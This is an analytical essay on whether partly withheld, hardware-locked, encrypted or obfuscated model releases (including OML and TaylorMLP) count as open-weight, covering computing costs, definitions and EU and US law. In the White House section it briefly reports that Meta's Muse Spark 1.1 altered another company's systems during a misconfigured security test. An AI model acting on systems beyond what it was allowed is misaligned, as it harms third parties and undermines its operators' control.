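Accuracy is less of an obstacle. In simulations by Park et al., encryption errors did not measurably worsen Llama-2-7B's or Llama-3-8B's text prediction, as long as the calculation kept about 12 bits of precision. You et al. measured a relative error of 0.035% in their model's final internal values.

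We can learn little from these results about publishing an encrypted model, because all four use unencrypted weights. No one seems to have published a run of a model this large with encrypted weights. Casper and colleagues' figure may be out of date for encrypted inference in general, but their doubts about the arrangement they describe still apply.

### What it would cost to encrypt the weights too

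Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying by weights, and that is the part that would become more expensive. *MOAI* (2026) breaks down the time for one layer of Llama-3-8B when only the input is encrypted:

| Step | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|
| Attention | 1.57 |
| Three other groups of multiplications by plain weights | 18.33 |
| Refreshing ciphertexts | 3.36 |
| Nonlinear function (SiLU) | 0.82 |
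| Total | 24.08 |

Over 32 layers, this comes to about 13 minutes for a single token. Multiplications by plain weights account for at least 76% of that time. If the weights were encrypted, each of these multiplications would involve two ciphertexts, which is slower and can use up more levels, requiring more frequent refreshing. A standard method for multiplying two encrypted matrices takes three levels, and Park and colleagues reduced this to one when one matrix is plain.

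The download would also be enormous. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two long lists of coefficients. With *Cachemir*'s settings, each list has 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits, so a full-size ciphertext takes up

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 ÷ 8 ≈ 28.9 million bytes.

Each ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, so each weight takes up about 880 bytes. At that rate, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill about 2.5 petabytes, roughly 1,600 times the size of the actual download. A developer could use smaller ciphertexts that allow fewer multiplications, but even at a twentieth of that size the file would be over 120 terabytes.

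K3 would be especially hard to run this way because it is a mixture-of-experts model, and its intermediate results determine which 16 of its 896 experts process each piece of text. The user's computer could not read the encrypted results, so it would have to run all 896 experts and cancel out the unwanted ones, which is 56 times as much work for this part of the model. The developer could decrypt the choice instead, but the user's computer would then have to contact the developer at every layer that has experts.

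Publishing encrypted weights moves this extra computation from the developer's server, which handles it when a prompt is hidden, to the user's hardware. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues estimated that fully homomorphic encryption often makes a calculation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, and called it infeasible for full-scale language models. The best hidden-prompt systems now do better, but someone who could afford the computing power to run an encrypted K3 could run the ordinary K3 many times over.

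### Encrypted weights and the six conditions

The answers in the table apply when anyone can download the encrypted model and the evaluation keys, the licence allows modification and sharing, and only the developer can decrypt. They do not depend on whether the developer also encrypts the inputs.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obtainable by anyone | No | People can get the ciphertext but not the weights |
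| Complete | Yes, but encrypted | The file includes every weight |
| Readable | No | Only the developer has the decryption key |
| Independently runnable | No | The user can do the calculation but cannot read the answer |
| Modifiable | In part | Users can change encrypted weights but need the developer to see the effect |
| Redistributable | In part | A copy is useful only if the developer decrypts results for its new owner |

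Whether users can obtain the weights is debatable. An encrypted file contains the weights in some sense, so it might meet a definition that mentions only downloading. It is also more useful than an ordinary encrypted file, because people can compute on it.

Even so, downloadable ciphertext should not count as obtainable weights, because people who download it cannot tell from the file whether it contains a model. A secure scheme makes it infeasible for anyone without the key to tell one set of encrypted numbers from another. If a developer published encrypted zeros and described them as a trained model, users would find out only when the developer decrypted an answer.

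Cheng and colleagues are more generous and rate cryptographic releases as "local", which they define as letting users deploy a model independently, "without relying on a central entity". This is hard to reconcile with their own design, in which the user runs the calculation locally but cannot read any result until the platform decrypts it. Casper and colleagues are right that users of such a release cannot independently run the full model, if running a model includes getting an answer from it.

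Cheng and colleagues also rate these releases as modifiable, and they have a better case here. In the Paillier example, a user can multiply the encrypted first weight, 683, by 36 and take the remainder after dividing by 1,225. The result, 88, is an encryption of 4, so the user has increased the weight by 1 without knowing what it was. Useful fine-tuning is much harder, because the gradients would be encrypted too, and calculating them would take even more computation than inference. A developer could also require proof that each result came from the original model and refuse to decrypt results from a modified one.

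The developer could end this dependence by publishing the decryption key, but anyone could then decrypt the weights and keep them. Ordinary homomorphic encryption has no equivalent of a key stored permanently in an approved machine, because the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights.

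## The argument that these are not open-weight releases, and the objections to it

Casper and colleagues deny the three techniques the open-weight label in one sentence of a footnote. Written out in full, their argument has two premises:

1. A release is open-weight only if the people who receive it can independently run the full model.
2. People who receive a model through split inference, hardware locking or homomorphic encryption cannot independently run the full model.

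It follows that releases using these techniques are not open-weight. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The footnote states the second premise, while the first is an unstated assumption. The words "only if" in the first premise mean that being able to run the model independently is necessary for an open-weight release, but not necessarily sufficient. A gated download, which approved people can run independently but which is not open to everyone, therefore does not refute the premise. A counterexample would have to be a release that deserves the label even though its recipients cannot run the full model independently.

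Common usage supports the first premise. The July 2026 industry letter describes open-weight models as models people can run on their own infrastructure. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. It also requires that users can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token. A split model whose server returns only the chosen token would fail that requirement even while the server was working.

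### Whether openness comes in degrees

One objection is that the first premise treats openness as all or nothing when it is a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues themselves say that release strategies are not simply closed or open, and they call publishing an encrypted model a "partially open" strategy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends several tiers of openness, with decisions based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context. On this view, a release of 95% of a model is more open than an API and less open than Kimi K3, and there is little point in asking whether it is truly open-weight.

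Releases can differ by degree and still fall on either side of a threshold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes model access as a gradient with a break where the weights become downloadable, because the developer cannot reverse the release after that. Similarly, the Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* acknowledges that some nonfree programs fall further short than others, but counts every program that lacks even one of four basic freedoms as nonfree.

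A threshold is useful only if something important changes there. Suppose a developer publishes an 80-layer model one layer at a time. Users need the server for every token whether they have 10 layers or 79, and they can run the model without it only once the last layer is published.

The degree view looks stronger if the scale measures how often users need the developer.

| Release | When users need the developer |
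|---|---|
| Split model | For every token |
| Encrypted weights | For every token or every answer |
| Key released after attestation | Each time the model starts |
| Key stored permanently in an approved machine | Once, during setup |
| Gated download | Once, before the download |
| Ordinary open-weight release | Never, once the weights are public |

If a hospital needs an attested key each time it restarts its machines, the developer can end the hospital's use of the model by refusing the next request. It could not do this if the key were stored permanently in the machine. The developer has this power even if the hospital restarts its machines only twice a year, which makes requesting keys hardly more trouble than needing the developer once. The threshold depends on who decides whether the model keeps running, rather than on how convenient the arrangement is.

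The objection does show that the label is crude. A bank would want to know whether a model that is "not open-weight" runs on its own premises or behind someone else's API, and it could learn this from a list of which of the six conditions the release meets. It would learn less from the term "open-weight" than it does now if the term covered every partly open release.

### Whether the definition should follow its purpose

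A critic could accept that there is a threshold but question where it is set. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that standards of openness differ because researchers have written them for different goals (operational, economic, legal, social and scientific). The first premise might suit some of these goals but not others.

If the goal is users' freedom, the premise is sound but too weak. The Free Software Foundation says people must be free to run a program on any kind of computer, "without being required to communicate about it" with the developer or any other specific entity. The mention of other entities matters for hardware locks because, if a developer handed its key service to an independent company, users would no longer depend on the developer but would still have to ask that company before starting the model. The foundation also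 says people must be free to study and change the program, share copies, and share modified versions. All four freedoms must be permanent, so a program is not free if its developer can revoke the licence of people who have done nothing wrong.

The foundation is more lenient about programs that simply work badly. A program that rejects reasonable inputs, or even fails every time, does not deny users the freedom to run it, because they can fix the code and publish the repaired version. By the same reasoning, a lock that users can study and try to remove is a nuisance but does not deny them freedom. This reasoning applies to the weights that resist compression, which people can read, run and retrain.

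Safety researchers often have another goal, to identify releases that end the developer's control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven powers a developer has over a model it hosts but loses over each downloaded copy: to monitor use, limit how fast people use the model, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue it.

A definition based on control would call a release open-weight if the developer lost these powers by making it. The table applies a shortened version of the list to four kinds of release, assuming that nobody breaks the locks or the encryption.

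| Power | Split model | Key released after attestation | Encrypted weights | Weights that resist compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes, if the server produces the answers | Only at each start, unless the approved program reports more | Yes, when it decrypts the answers | No |
| Limit how much they use it | Yes | Only through the approved program | Yes | No |
| Cut off one user | Yes | At the next start or renewal | Yes | No |
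| Update safeguards | On the server | By approving only a newer version | By refusing to decrypt some answers | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | At the next start or renewal | Yes | No |

The freedom-based and control-based definitions agree about all four cases. In the first three, the developer has something users need, so they depend on it and it keeps control. In the fourth, it has nothing they need and keeps no control.

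The two definitions differ on a sealed model that runs forever on any computer but nobody can read or change. It would not be open by the foundation's standard. Its developer could not monitor or withdraw it, but users could not remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. This case is not a counterexample to the first premise, because people can run the sealed model independently.

A split model whose missing layer is easy to rebuild is a better counterexample. A rival company that can rebuild the layer cheaply can keep using the model after the server is switched off. Someone worried about misuse should therefore treat the release much like an open-weight one. Calling it open-weight would still be misleading, because ordinary users would need the server until somebody rebuilt the layer and shared it. The control-based view is a good reason to test how well a split protects the model, but not to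 drop the first premise.

The label also shouldn't depend on how dangerous a model is. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and wants risk to be judged by testing for both open and closed models. A small, harmless model with public weights is still open-weight, even if no one is concerned that its developer has lost control of it.

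### Hardware locks as counterexamples

The second premise covers three techniques, so a single exception makes it false. It holds for split inference and for encrypted weights that only the developer can decrypt, but it fails for some forms of hardware locking. Weights that resist compression run on any sufficiently powerful machine, and if a lock is based on the fingerprint of a chip on general sale, anyone who buys or rents the right chip can open it.

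Casper and colleagues could reply that they meant something narrower by hardware locking. They describe it as linking a model to "specific, secure hardware" and certifying that the model can run there, which does not sound like training weights to fail at low precision. But the narrower meaning also has an exception, because the owner of a machine with a permanently stored key can run the full model without the developer. The footnote's conclusion is still right in this case because the owner cannot read or modify the weights, but the reason it gives is wrong.

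A corrected second premise would apply to split inference, to encrypted weights that only the developer can decrypt, and to hardware locks that need a fresh key or permission from the developer. This version is true, although almost by definition for hardware locks. It is also harder to apply, because the name of the technique no longer settles whether a model is covered. For each hardware-locked model, someone has to find out what the developer must do after the download.

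The corrected premise also does not cover the chip's manufacturer. Attestation relies on certificates that the manufacturer issues and can revoke, so a developer could give up all its power over a model and still leave users dependent on the manufacturer. The footnote's phrase "independently run" does not specify who users must be independent of. The Free Software Foundation's standard would rule out dependence on either the developer or the manufacturer.

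### A rival idea of openness: OML

Cheng and colleagues think developers should not have to choose between open weights and an API. Their plan for encrypted weights is one version of a broader proposal they call OML, for open-access, monetizable and loyal. An OML model is open-access because anyone can download it and run it locally, monetizable because the owner can charge for each use, and loyal because it works properly only with the owner's prior permission.

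An ordinary model M takes an input x and gives the answer M(x). The OML version, M′, needs a permission p as well:

1. The user's computer calculates h(x), a code tied to that particular input, and sends it to the owner.
2. If the owner approves, it signs the code with a secret key and returns the result, pₓ.
3. The user runs M′(x, pₓ) on their own machine.

An ideal OML model meets four conditions. In the table, D measures how different two answers are, and T measures how much computation a calculation takes. The three ε values are limits chosen for each model, and ε₂ is larger than ε₁.

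| Promise | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The owner issues pₓ only for inputs it approves | Every use needs permission |
| Fidelity | D(M′(x, pₓ), M(x)) ≤ ε₁ | With permission, the answer is about as good as the original |
| Protection | D(M′(x, p), M(x)) > ε₂ for any invalid p | Without permission, the answer is clearly worse |
| Overhead | T(M′, (x, pₓ)) ≤ (1 + ε₃) × T(M, x) | The OML version costs little more to run |

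There is a good case for calling such a model open. Many people want open weights for practical reasons, such as keeping their data in-house or being sure the model will not change without warning, and an OML model could offer both. A hospital would run the whole model on its own computers and send out only h(x), which need not reveal the patient's record, and the owner could not quietly replace the hospital's copy. Cheng and colleagues compare this to compiled software, which people download and use without seeing the source code.

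In slides about the proposal, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that follows published rules automatically, could do the small secret part of the work instead of the owner. It could give permission to anyone who paid the published price. The model would then keep running even if the developer closed down. In that form, OML might satisfy the first premise, because users could run the full model on their own equipment with no further action by the developer.

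Even so, OML lets people use a model without giving them its weights. Users would need permission for every input, even if a program granted that permission, and could not read the protected parts. Cheng and colleagues accept this distinction, writing in their slides that "open" here means "open-access" instead of "open-weight". Their proposal is therefore an alternative to open-weight release and does not conflict with Casper and colleagues' conclusion.

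OML's privacy also conflicts with its loyalty. If h(x) hides the input, the owner can decide who uses the model and how often, but cannot tell a harmful request from a harmless one. The owner could insist on seeing the input, but then the hospital would have to send out its patient data. Achieving both would take a further technique, such as a proof that a hidden input follows the rules.

### What OML can and cannot guarantee

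An OML model can't simply check the permission and then run M, because a user can find the check and delete it. The check has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues prove three results about the extent to which this is possible.

No OML model is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can query the model on every input and record the answers in a table. The attacker can then use the table in place of the model, without permission.

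Second, Cheng and colleagues prove that OML is possible in principle if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the kind of model in question and nobody can forge the owner's signatures. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, which means an attacker could not separate the check from the model. Cheng and colleagues use the construction to show that the goal is coherent, but do not recommend it as a practical design.

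Third, each permitted answer helps an attacker build a copy. Suppose the attacker collects N answers to random inputs and fits a model to them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the copy's average squared error is no more than ε once

N ≥ C × (V + log(1/δ)) ÷ ε²,

where V measures the complexity of the family of models the attacker is choosing from and C is a constant. Halving ε takes about four times as many answers. An owner who wants to prevent copies of a given quality must therefore limit how many answers it permits.

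This limit may rarely matter for the largest models, because their V is presumably enormous. The result also depends on the assumption that the attacker can find the best-fitting model, which could take as much computation as training one. Still, a cap on answers is hard to reconcile with a model being open to everyone, especially as users could pool the answers they had each paid for.

None of the designs that enforce permission in advance delivers all four promised properties for a large model today. Cheng and colleagues rate ordinary software obfuscation as efficient but vulnerable to a determined attacker, and homomorphic encryption as secure but far too slow. They thought enclaves unsuitable for large models because no protected graphics chips were on sale. Nvidia's H100 is such a chip, so that objection does not hold, but an enclave still requires trust in the chipmaker.

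### OML 1.0

OML 1.0, the version that works now, drops the requirement to get permission in advance. The owner fine-tunes the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, called fingerprints, and then hands over the weights. Companies that want to host the model first sign a licence, promise to report every use and put up money as collateral. Testers later send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the unusual answer and there is no record that the company reported that use, the company loses its collateral.

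If a company fails to report a fraction α of its queries, the chance that n independent secret questions catch it is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

If a tenth of queries go unreported and there are 50 questions, this comes to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Cheng and colleagues found that a model with about 7 billion parameters could learn around 1,000 fingerprints and stay almost as accurate as before. With up to 2,000 fingerprints, roughly half or more survived ordinary fine-tuning. In their slides, they report embedding 24,576 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B with no measurable loss on standard tests.

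These are good results for catching dishonest companies that offer a model to the public, but they fall well short of the ideal. The slides describe OML 1.0 as a version "without Loyalty" and list its weaknesses: testers cannot detect private use, a company with the weights may be able to identify the fingerprints, and the owner cannot revoke access after granting it. Catching misuse the next day is also little help if one harmful answer can cause serious damage.

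OML 1.0 is closer to an open-weight release than the ideal version is because it controls less. Companies that sign the licence get all the weights in a form they can read, fine-tune and run without asking anyone. This amounts to a gated download with a good way of detecting licence breaches. If the owner put the same file on a public website, it would be an open-weight release with a strict licence, even with the fingerprints.

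### Weights in disguise: TaylorMLP

*Taylor Unswift* describes TaylorMLP, a method for publishing a model that users can run locally without permission. To disguise some of the weights, the developer replaces them with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function near a chosen point. The user's computer can calculate the model's answers from these coefficients without having the original weights.

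Using more terms makes the answers more accurate and the model slower. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, with accuracy averaged over four tests.

| Version | Highest power in the series | Seconds per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.031 | 44.0% |
| TaylorMLP | 0 | 0.036 | 20.7% |
| TaylorMLP | 2 | 0.068 | 43.4% |
| TaylorMLP | 4 | 0.134 | 44.0% |
| TaylorMLP | 8 | 0.324 | 44.1% |

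The model is deliberately slow, so that users can try it on private data at perhaps three to seven tokens per second and then ask the developer for the original weights if they want to use it at scale. The designers reported that nobody could reconstruct those weights from the coefficients. When they tried to fine-tune replacement weights in Mistral-7B, its average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 7.8%.

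If the disguise worked, TaylorMLP would be a clear example of a release that people can run independently but that is not open-weight. Users could run the full model offline indefinitely, and the developer could not monitor or stop them. But users could not read the disguised weights or fine-tune the model in the usual way, so the release would not meet the industry letter's definition. This is consistent with the first premise, under which independent running is necessary but not sufficient for a release to be open-weight.

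TaylorMLP did not keep the weights hidden. In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied it to six models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and recovered more than 99% of the hidden weights in every model, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the true value. The attack on the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, and the most expensive attack would have cost about 22 cents in rented computing time.

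This result overturns the more favourable evidence from TaylorMLP's designers, whose tests showed that one kind of attack failed. Yang and colleagues found another that succeeded. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes a common pattern in which designers of disguised models try a few obvious ways of reversing the disguise, see them fail and declare the method secure. Yang and colleagues want developers to state exactly what an attacker must be unable to do, prove it from accepted assumptions, and still invite attacks.

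### Four thought experiments

Suppose a developer publishes 79 of a model's 80 layers and keeps the last one on its server. By the first premise, this is not an open-weight release, although users have almost 99% of the weights. The Free Software Foundation has a rule for a similar case, in which one program automatically starts another. Anyone who distributes the first program unchanged has to check whether both are free, because users will need both. If they change the first program so that it no longer uses the second, they only have to check the first.

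Under the same rule, releasing the 79 layers would count as a complete release if the last layer were identical to one that the developer had already published with an older model, because users could put the two together. Training a substitute for the last layer worked well in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but it would not make the release complete, because the developer would still not have published that layer.

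Suppose the developer publishes all the weights in encrypted form and promises to publish the key in a year. Until then, people cannot use the weights, so the model is not open-weight. It becomes open-weight when the developer publishes the key, even though nobody has to download the model again. The developer's promise may be quite reliable. Moonshot AI, for example, published Kimi K3's weights on the date it had set, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). But the developer could still change its mind during the year.

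If the developer had given the key to trustees with binding instructions to publish it after a year, then from the first day it could no longer stop the release. The model would still not be open-weight during that year, because nobody could run it. A definition meant for users should depend on when they get the weights, whereas someone assessing the risk should look at when the decision becomes irreversible. In an ordinary release, these happen at the same time.

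The third case is a hypothetical small model that runs only on a chip found in most people's phones. Far more people could run it than could run Kimi K3, yet it might be less open. If the model needs a key from the developer each time it starts, the number of people who own the chip makes no difference. If every chip already contains the key and never reveals the weights, the model is open-access, because most people can run it independently but cannot read or modify it. It is reasonable to call the release open-weight only if the chip's owners can get at the unlocked weights.

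The chip may also not stay popular. Programmers can adapt K3 to new hardware because they have its weights, but a model sealed inside the phone chip would gradually disappear with the phones if the chip went out of production. A lock that excludes hardly anyone today could therefore exclude nearly everyone in 20 years.

Finally, suppose someone breaks the lock, as Yang and colleagues did with TaylorMLP, and publishes the method. Anyone with the developer's file can then recover the weights for a few cents and read, fine-tune and share them. The developer has not agreed to this, and the licence may forbid it. But none of it requires the developer's cooperation, and the model would keep working if the developer closed down.

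### Becoming open-weight without the developer

The broken lock raises the question of whether a release can become open-weight without any action by the developer. Whether a model is open-weight depends on what the public can do with it now, while a release is something a person or company does. If a hacker steals a closed model's weights and puts them online, the model becomes open-weight, but its developer has not made an open-weight release. The definition in Casper and colleagues' introduction mentions only public downloading, so it would include a leaked model.

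A broken lock is less clear-cut than a theft because the developer did publish the file. Someone who recovers the weights and posts them has made the unlocked release. But if someone posts only a cheap method for recovering them, the public gets the weights from the developer's own file. It then makes sense to say the developer's release has become open-weight, even though the developer intended the opposite and did nothing further. The change happens when the method becomes widely usable, because until then people cannot take advantage of the weakness.

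This possibility affects locked and encrypted models differently from split ones. A locked or encrypted file contains all the weights, so the developer relies on the protection lasting as long as the copies do. A split download leaves out the layers kept on the server, so no later discovery can extract them from it directly. People would have to infer them from the server's answers, train a substitute, or wait for a leak. If the split is well chosen, withholding weights is therefore safer for the developer in the long run than publishing them locked or encrypted, even though publishing them that way may seem to give users more.

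The developer also has no good remedy once a lock fails. Yang and colleagues point out that a developer cannot easily move a model already released with TaylorMLP to a better scheme. It can protect its next model differently, but it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

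## What the open-weight label changes in law

Some laws and policies treat a model differently if its developer has released it openly. They rarely use the term "open-weight", and their thresholds for openness differ. The European Union's AI Act refers to free and open-source licences, the White House reportedly refers to closed-source models, and California's law on frontier models (the most capable ones) counts every kind of release as deployment. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on how any of these rules apply to split inference, hardware locking or homomorphic encryption, so any answer is an interpretation of the wording.

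### The European Union's open-source exemption

The AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) usually count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A developer becomes a provider when it makes the model available in the EU, whether through an API, as a download or by copying it onto a customer's machines. The Act therefore covers models released with any of the three techniques, and the open-weight label affects only which duties apply.

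Article 53(2) of the EU AI Act lifts some duties for developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. They must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information about its architecture and use. Recital 103, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that developers may not charge for any of this. The Commission also rules out other ways of making money from access, which it calls monetisation.

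According to the law firm Slaughter and May's guide *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, the open-source exemption lifts three duties and leaves two in place. It does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra duties.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
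| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Does not apply | Applies |

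The Commission considers a developer that publishes its weights and describes its model to be transparent already, and so to need fewer disclosure duties. The duties covering training data and copyright compliance remain because weights reveal little about either.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Publishing the weights shows outsiders how a model is built, but Slaughter and May explain that openness is not enough to reduce the risks of the most powerful models.

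A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text. For a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters, the threshold corresponds to

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens,

or about 16 trillion, which is not unusual for a large model. The exemption is therefore worth most to developers of small and medium-sized models.

K3's licence would probably disqualify it anyway. The Commission rejects licences that add terms for users above a certain size or require separate commercial licences for particular uses, and Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to K3.

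### How the exemption applies to the three techniques

A developer could publish an encrypted model under a licence that permits everything. The licence would satisfy the Act, although nobody could exercise the rights it grants. The Commission closes this gap by requiring developers to publish the weights "in a format, and with a degree of clarity and specificity" that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. On that wording, these are the likely results:

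| Release | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Split model | No | Some of the weights are not public |
| Key released after attestation | No | Users never get weights they can read or freely modify |
| Encrypted weights | No | Users cannot read the weights or the model's answers |
| Weights scrambled with a chip's fingerprint | Uncertain | Owners of an approved chip can do everything, and other people nothing |
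| Weights that resist compression | Yes, with a suitable licence | The weights are public and readable |

The Commission allows reasonable measures such as verifying users, provided they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Some gated downloads could therefore qualify for the exemption if the developer sends the plain weights to users once it has checked their identities. A developer that uses attestation might argue that its key broker is also only a safety check, but this doesn't help much with an enclave, because approved users still cannot read the weights.

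The fingerprint lock is harder to judge. The licence could let owners of an approved chip share unlocked copies, but nobody else can use the file as published. The developer's case would be weaker if it sold the chip itself. The Commission counts charging for support or services as monetisation if the model would not work without them. A chip isn't exactly a service, but the effect on users is the same.

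The rule on monetisation also applies to a developer that charges for running the last layers of a split model or for decrypting answers. Making the service free might not be enough to avoid the rule, because the Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A developer that kept people's prompts to study how they use a partly released model might not meet that standard, even if its motive was safety.

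Withholding weights can also make it unclear who is responsible for a modified model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model usually becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original. The Commission says control of the weights may help determine whether the developer or the customer made the modification. If a hospital fine-tunes 76 layers with gradients from the developer's server, the hospital and the developer each control some of the weights. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold at present.

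The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to recall a model, which the provider can do with a split model but not with plain weights.

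### The White House testing framework

US President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to create a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The order did not define the "covered frontier models" that the process would apply to, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

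Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August. The White House had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders know its contents only through people who attended briefings. Several of them told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework excludes open models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. "State-of-the-art" and "national security risk" have no clear definition. In September, one source told Axios (in another *Scoop*, 2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

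If these accounts are right, the treatment of the three techniques depends on what "closed-source" means. A split model, a model behind an attested key and an encrypted model would probably all be closed, because users lack some of the weights or cannot read them. Weights that resist compression would probably be open. But a developer that publishes 95% of a model could argue that it isn't closed, and no public text settles the matter.

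On this reading, the framework places a heavier burden on a cautious developer than on an incautious one. Suppose a company publishes 76 of a model's 80 layers in January and the other four in July. The model counts as closed in January, so the government could ask to review it for up to 30 days before that release. A company that published all 80 layers in January would be outside the framework, even though it could never withdraw the model.

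MacCarthy (2026) makes a similar objection in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a misconfigured security test, and Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt version 1.2 from the same testing because of the planned release.

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* gives two likely reasons for the exclusion. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, which would make a safety review fairly ineffective, and the government wants US companies to publish more open models to compete with Chinese ones. The second reason is a coherent policy, whatever its risks. The first is weaker. The framework is meant to test what models can do in cybersecurity, and removing a model's safeguards does not make it worse at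 hacking, so removable safeguards are a reason to test the model without them rather than to exempt it.

The exclusion may not last. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

### California's definition of "deploy"

California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

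These kinds of availability are joined by "or", so any one is enough, and API access and open weights both count as deployment. The public can use a split, attested or encrypted model as long as the developer cooperates, so offering one is probably deployment too, whether the release is called open or closed.

The definition has an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A developer could therefore let a few research groups test a split model without that counting as deployment. The developer would have trouble claiming the exception for a split model offered to everyone, even if it hoped to learn from the experience before publishing the rest of it, because most people would simply be using the model.

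If a developer publishes an encrypted file and promises to publish the key in a year, people can copy the file immediately, but it is debatable whether they are copying a model or only data that will later become one.

Openness may matter more under the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". One kind is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. A developer that publishes plain weights under a permissive licence has authorised people to read and change them, whereas someone who broke into an enclave to get the weights would have no authorisation. A death resulting from such access or modification could therefore fall into this category for a locked model but not for an open one, though it might still count under another category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

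The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, defined "deploy" to cover releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", and expressly included open-source releases. That wording is harder to apply to a split model, which is partly in the developer's custody and partly on users' machines.

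Congress may replace California's rules. The proposed FRONTIER Act would move state laws on frontier safety to the federal level, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In September, the bill's supporters hoped for a hearing in November.

### Bills in Congress on open and closed models

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and compare them publicly with models from foreign adversaries. Representative Gabe Evans introduced it on 27 August 2026, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, sending it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

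The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would help "qualified open models". *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) describes these as models that US persons develop and make available. Models from certain foreign countries, or from organisations those countries control, do not qualify. The summary includes no technical test, such as a requirement that the weights be complete or readable. A definition based on nationality alone would let a US company seek support for a split model while excluding a fully downloadable one from China.

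Other bills would protect closed models. U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of "closed-source, American-owned" models. A House committee approved an amended version on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). A similar Senate bill followed in August and went to the banking committee. A developer that publishes 76 of its model's 80 layers and worries that someone will extract the other four would want the model to count as closed-source under these bills.

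### Reasons to claim or avoid the label

A US developer could therefore want the Commerce Department to treat a split model as open and the courts to treat it as closed. The table lists the possible legal consequences of each label under the rules and bills discussed so far.

| Rule or bill | If the model is open | If the model is closed |
|---|---|---|
| EU exemption | Fewer duties to provide information, unless the model has systemic risk | All the usual duties |
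| White House framework | No government review | Voluntary review before release |
| California's definition of "deploy" | No advantage | No advantage |
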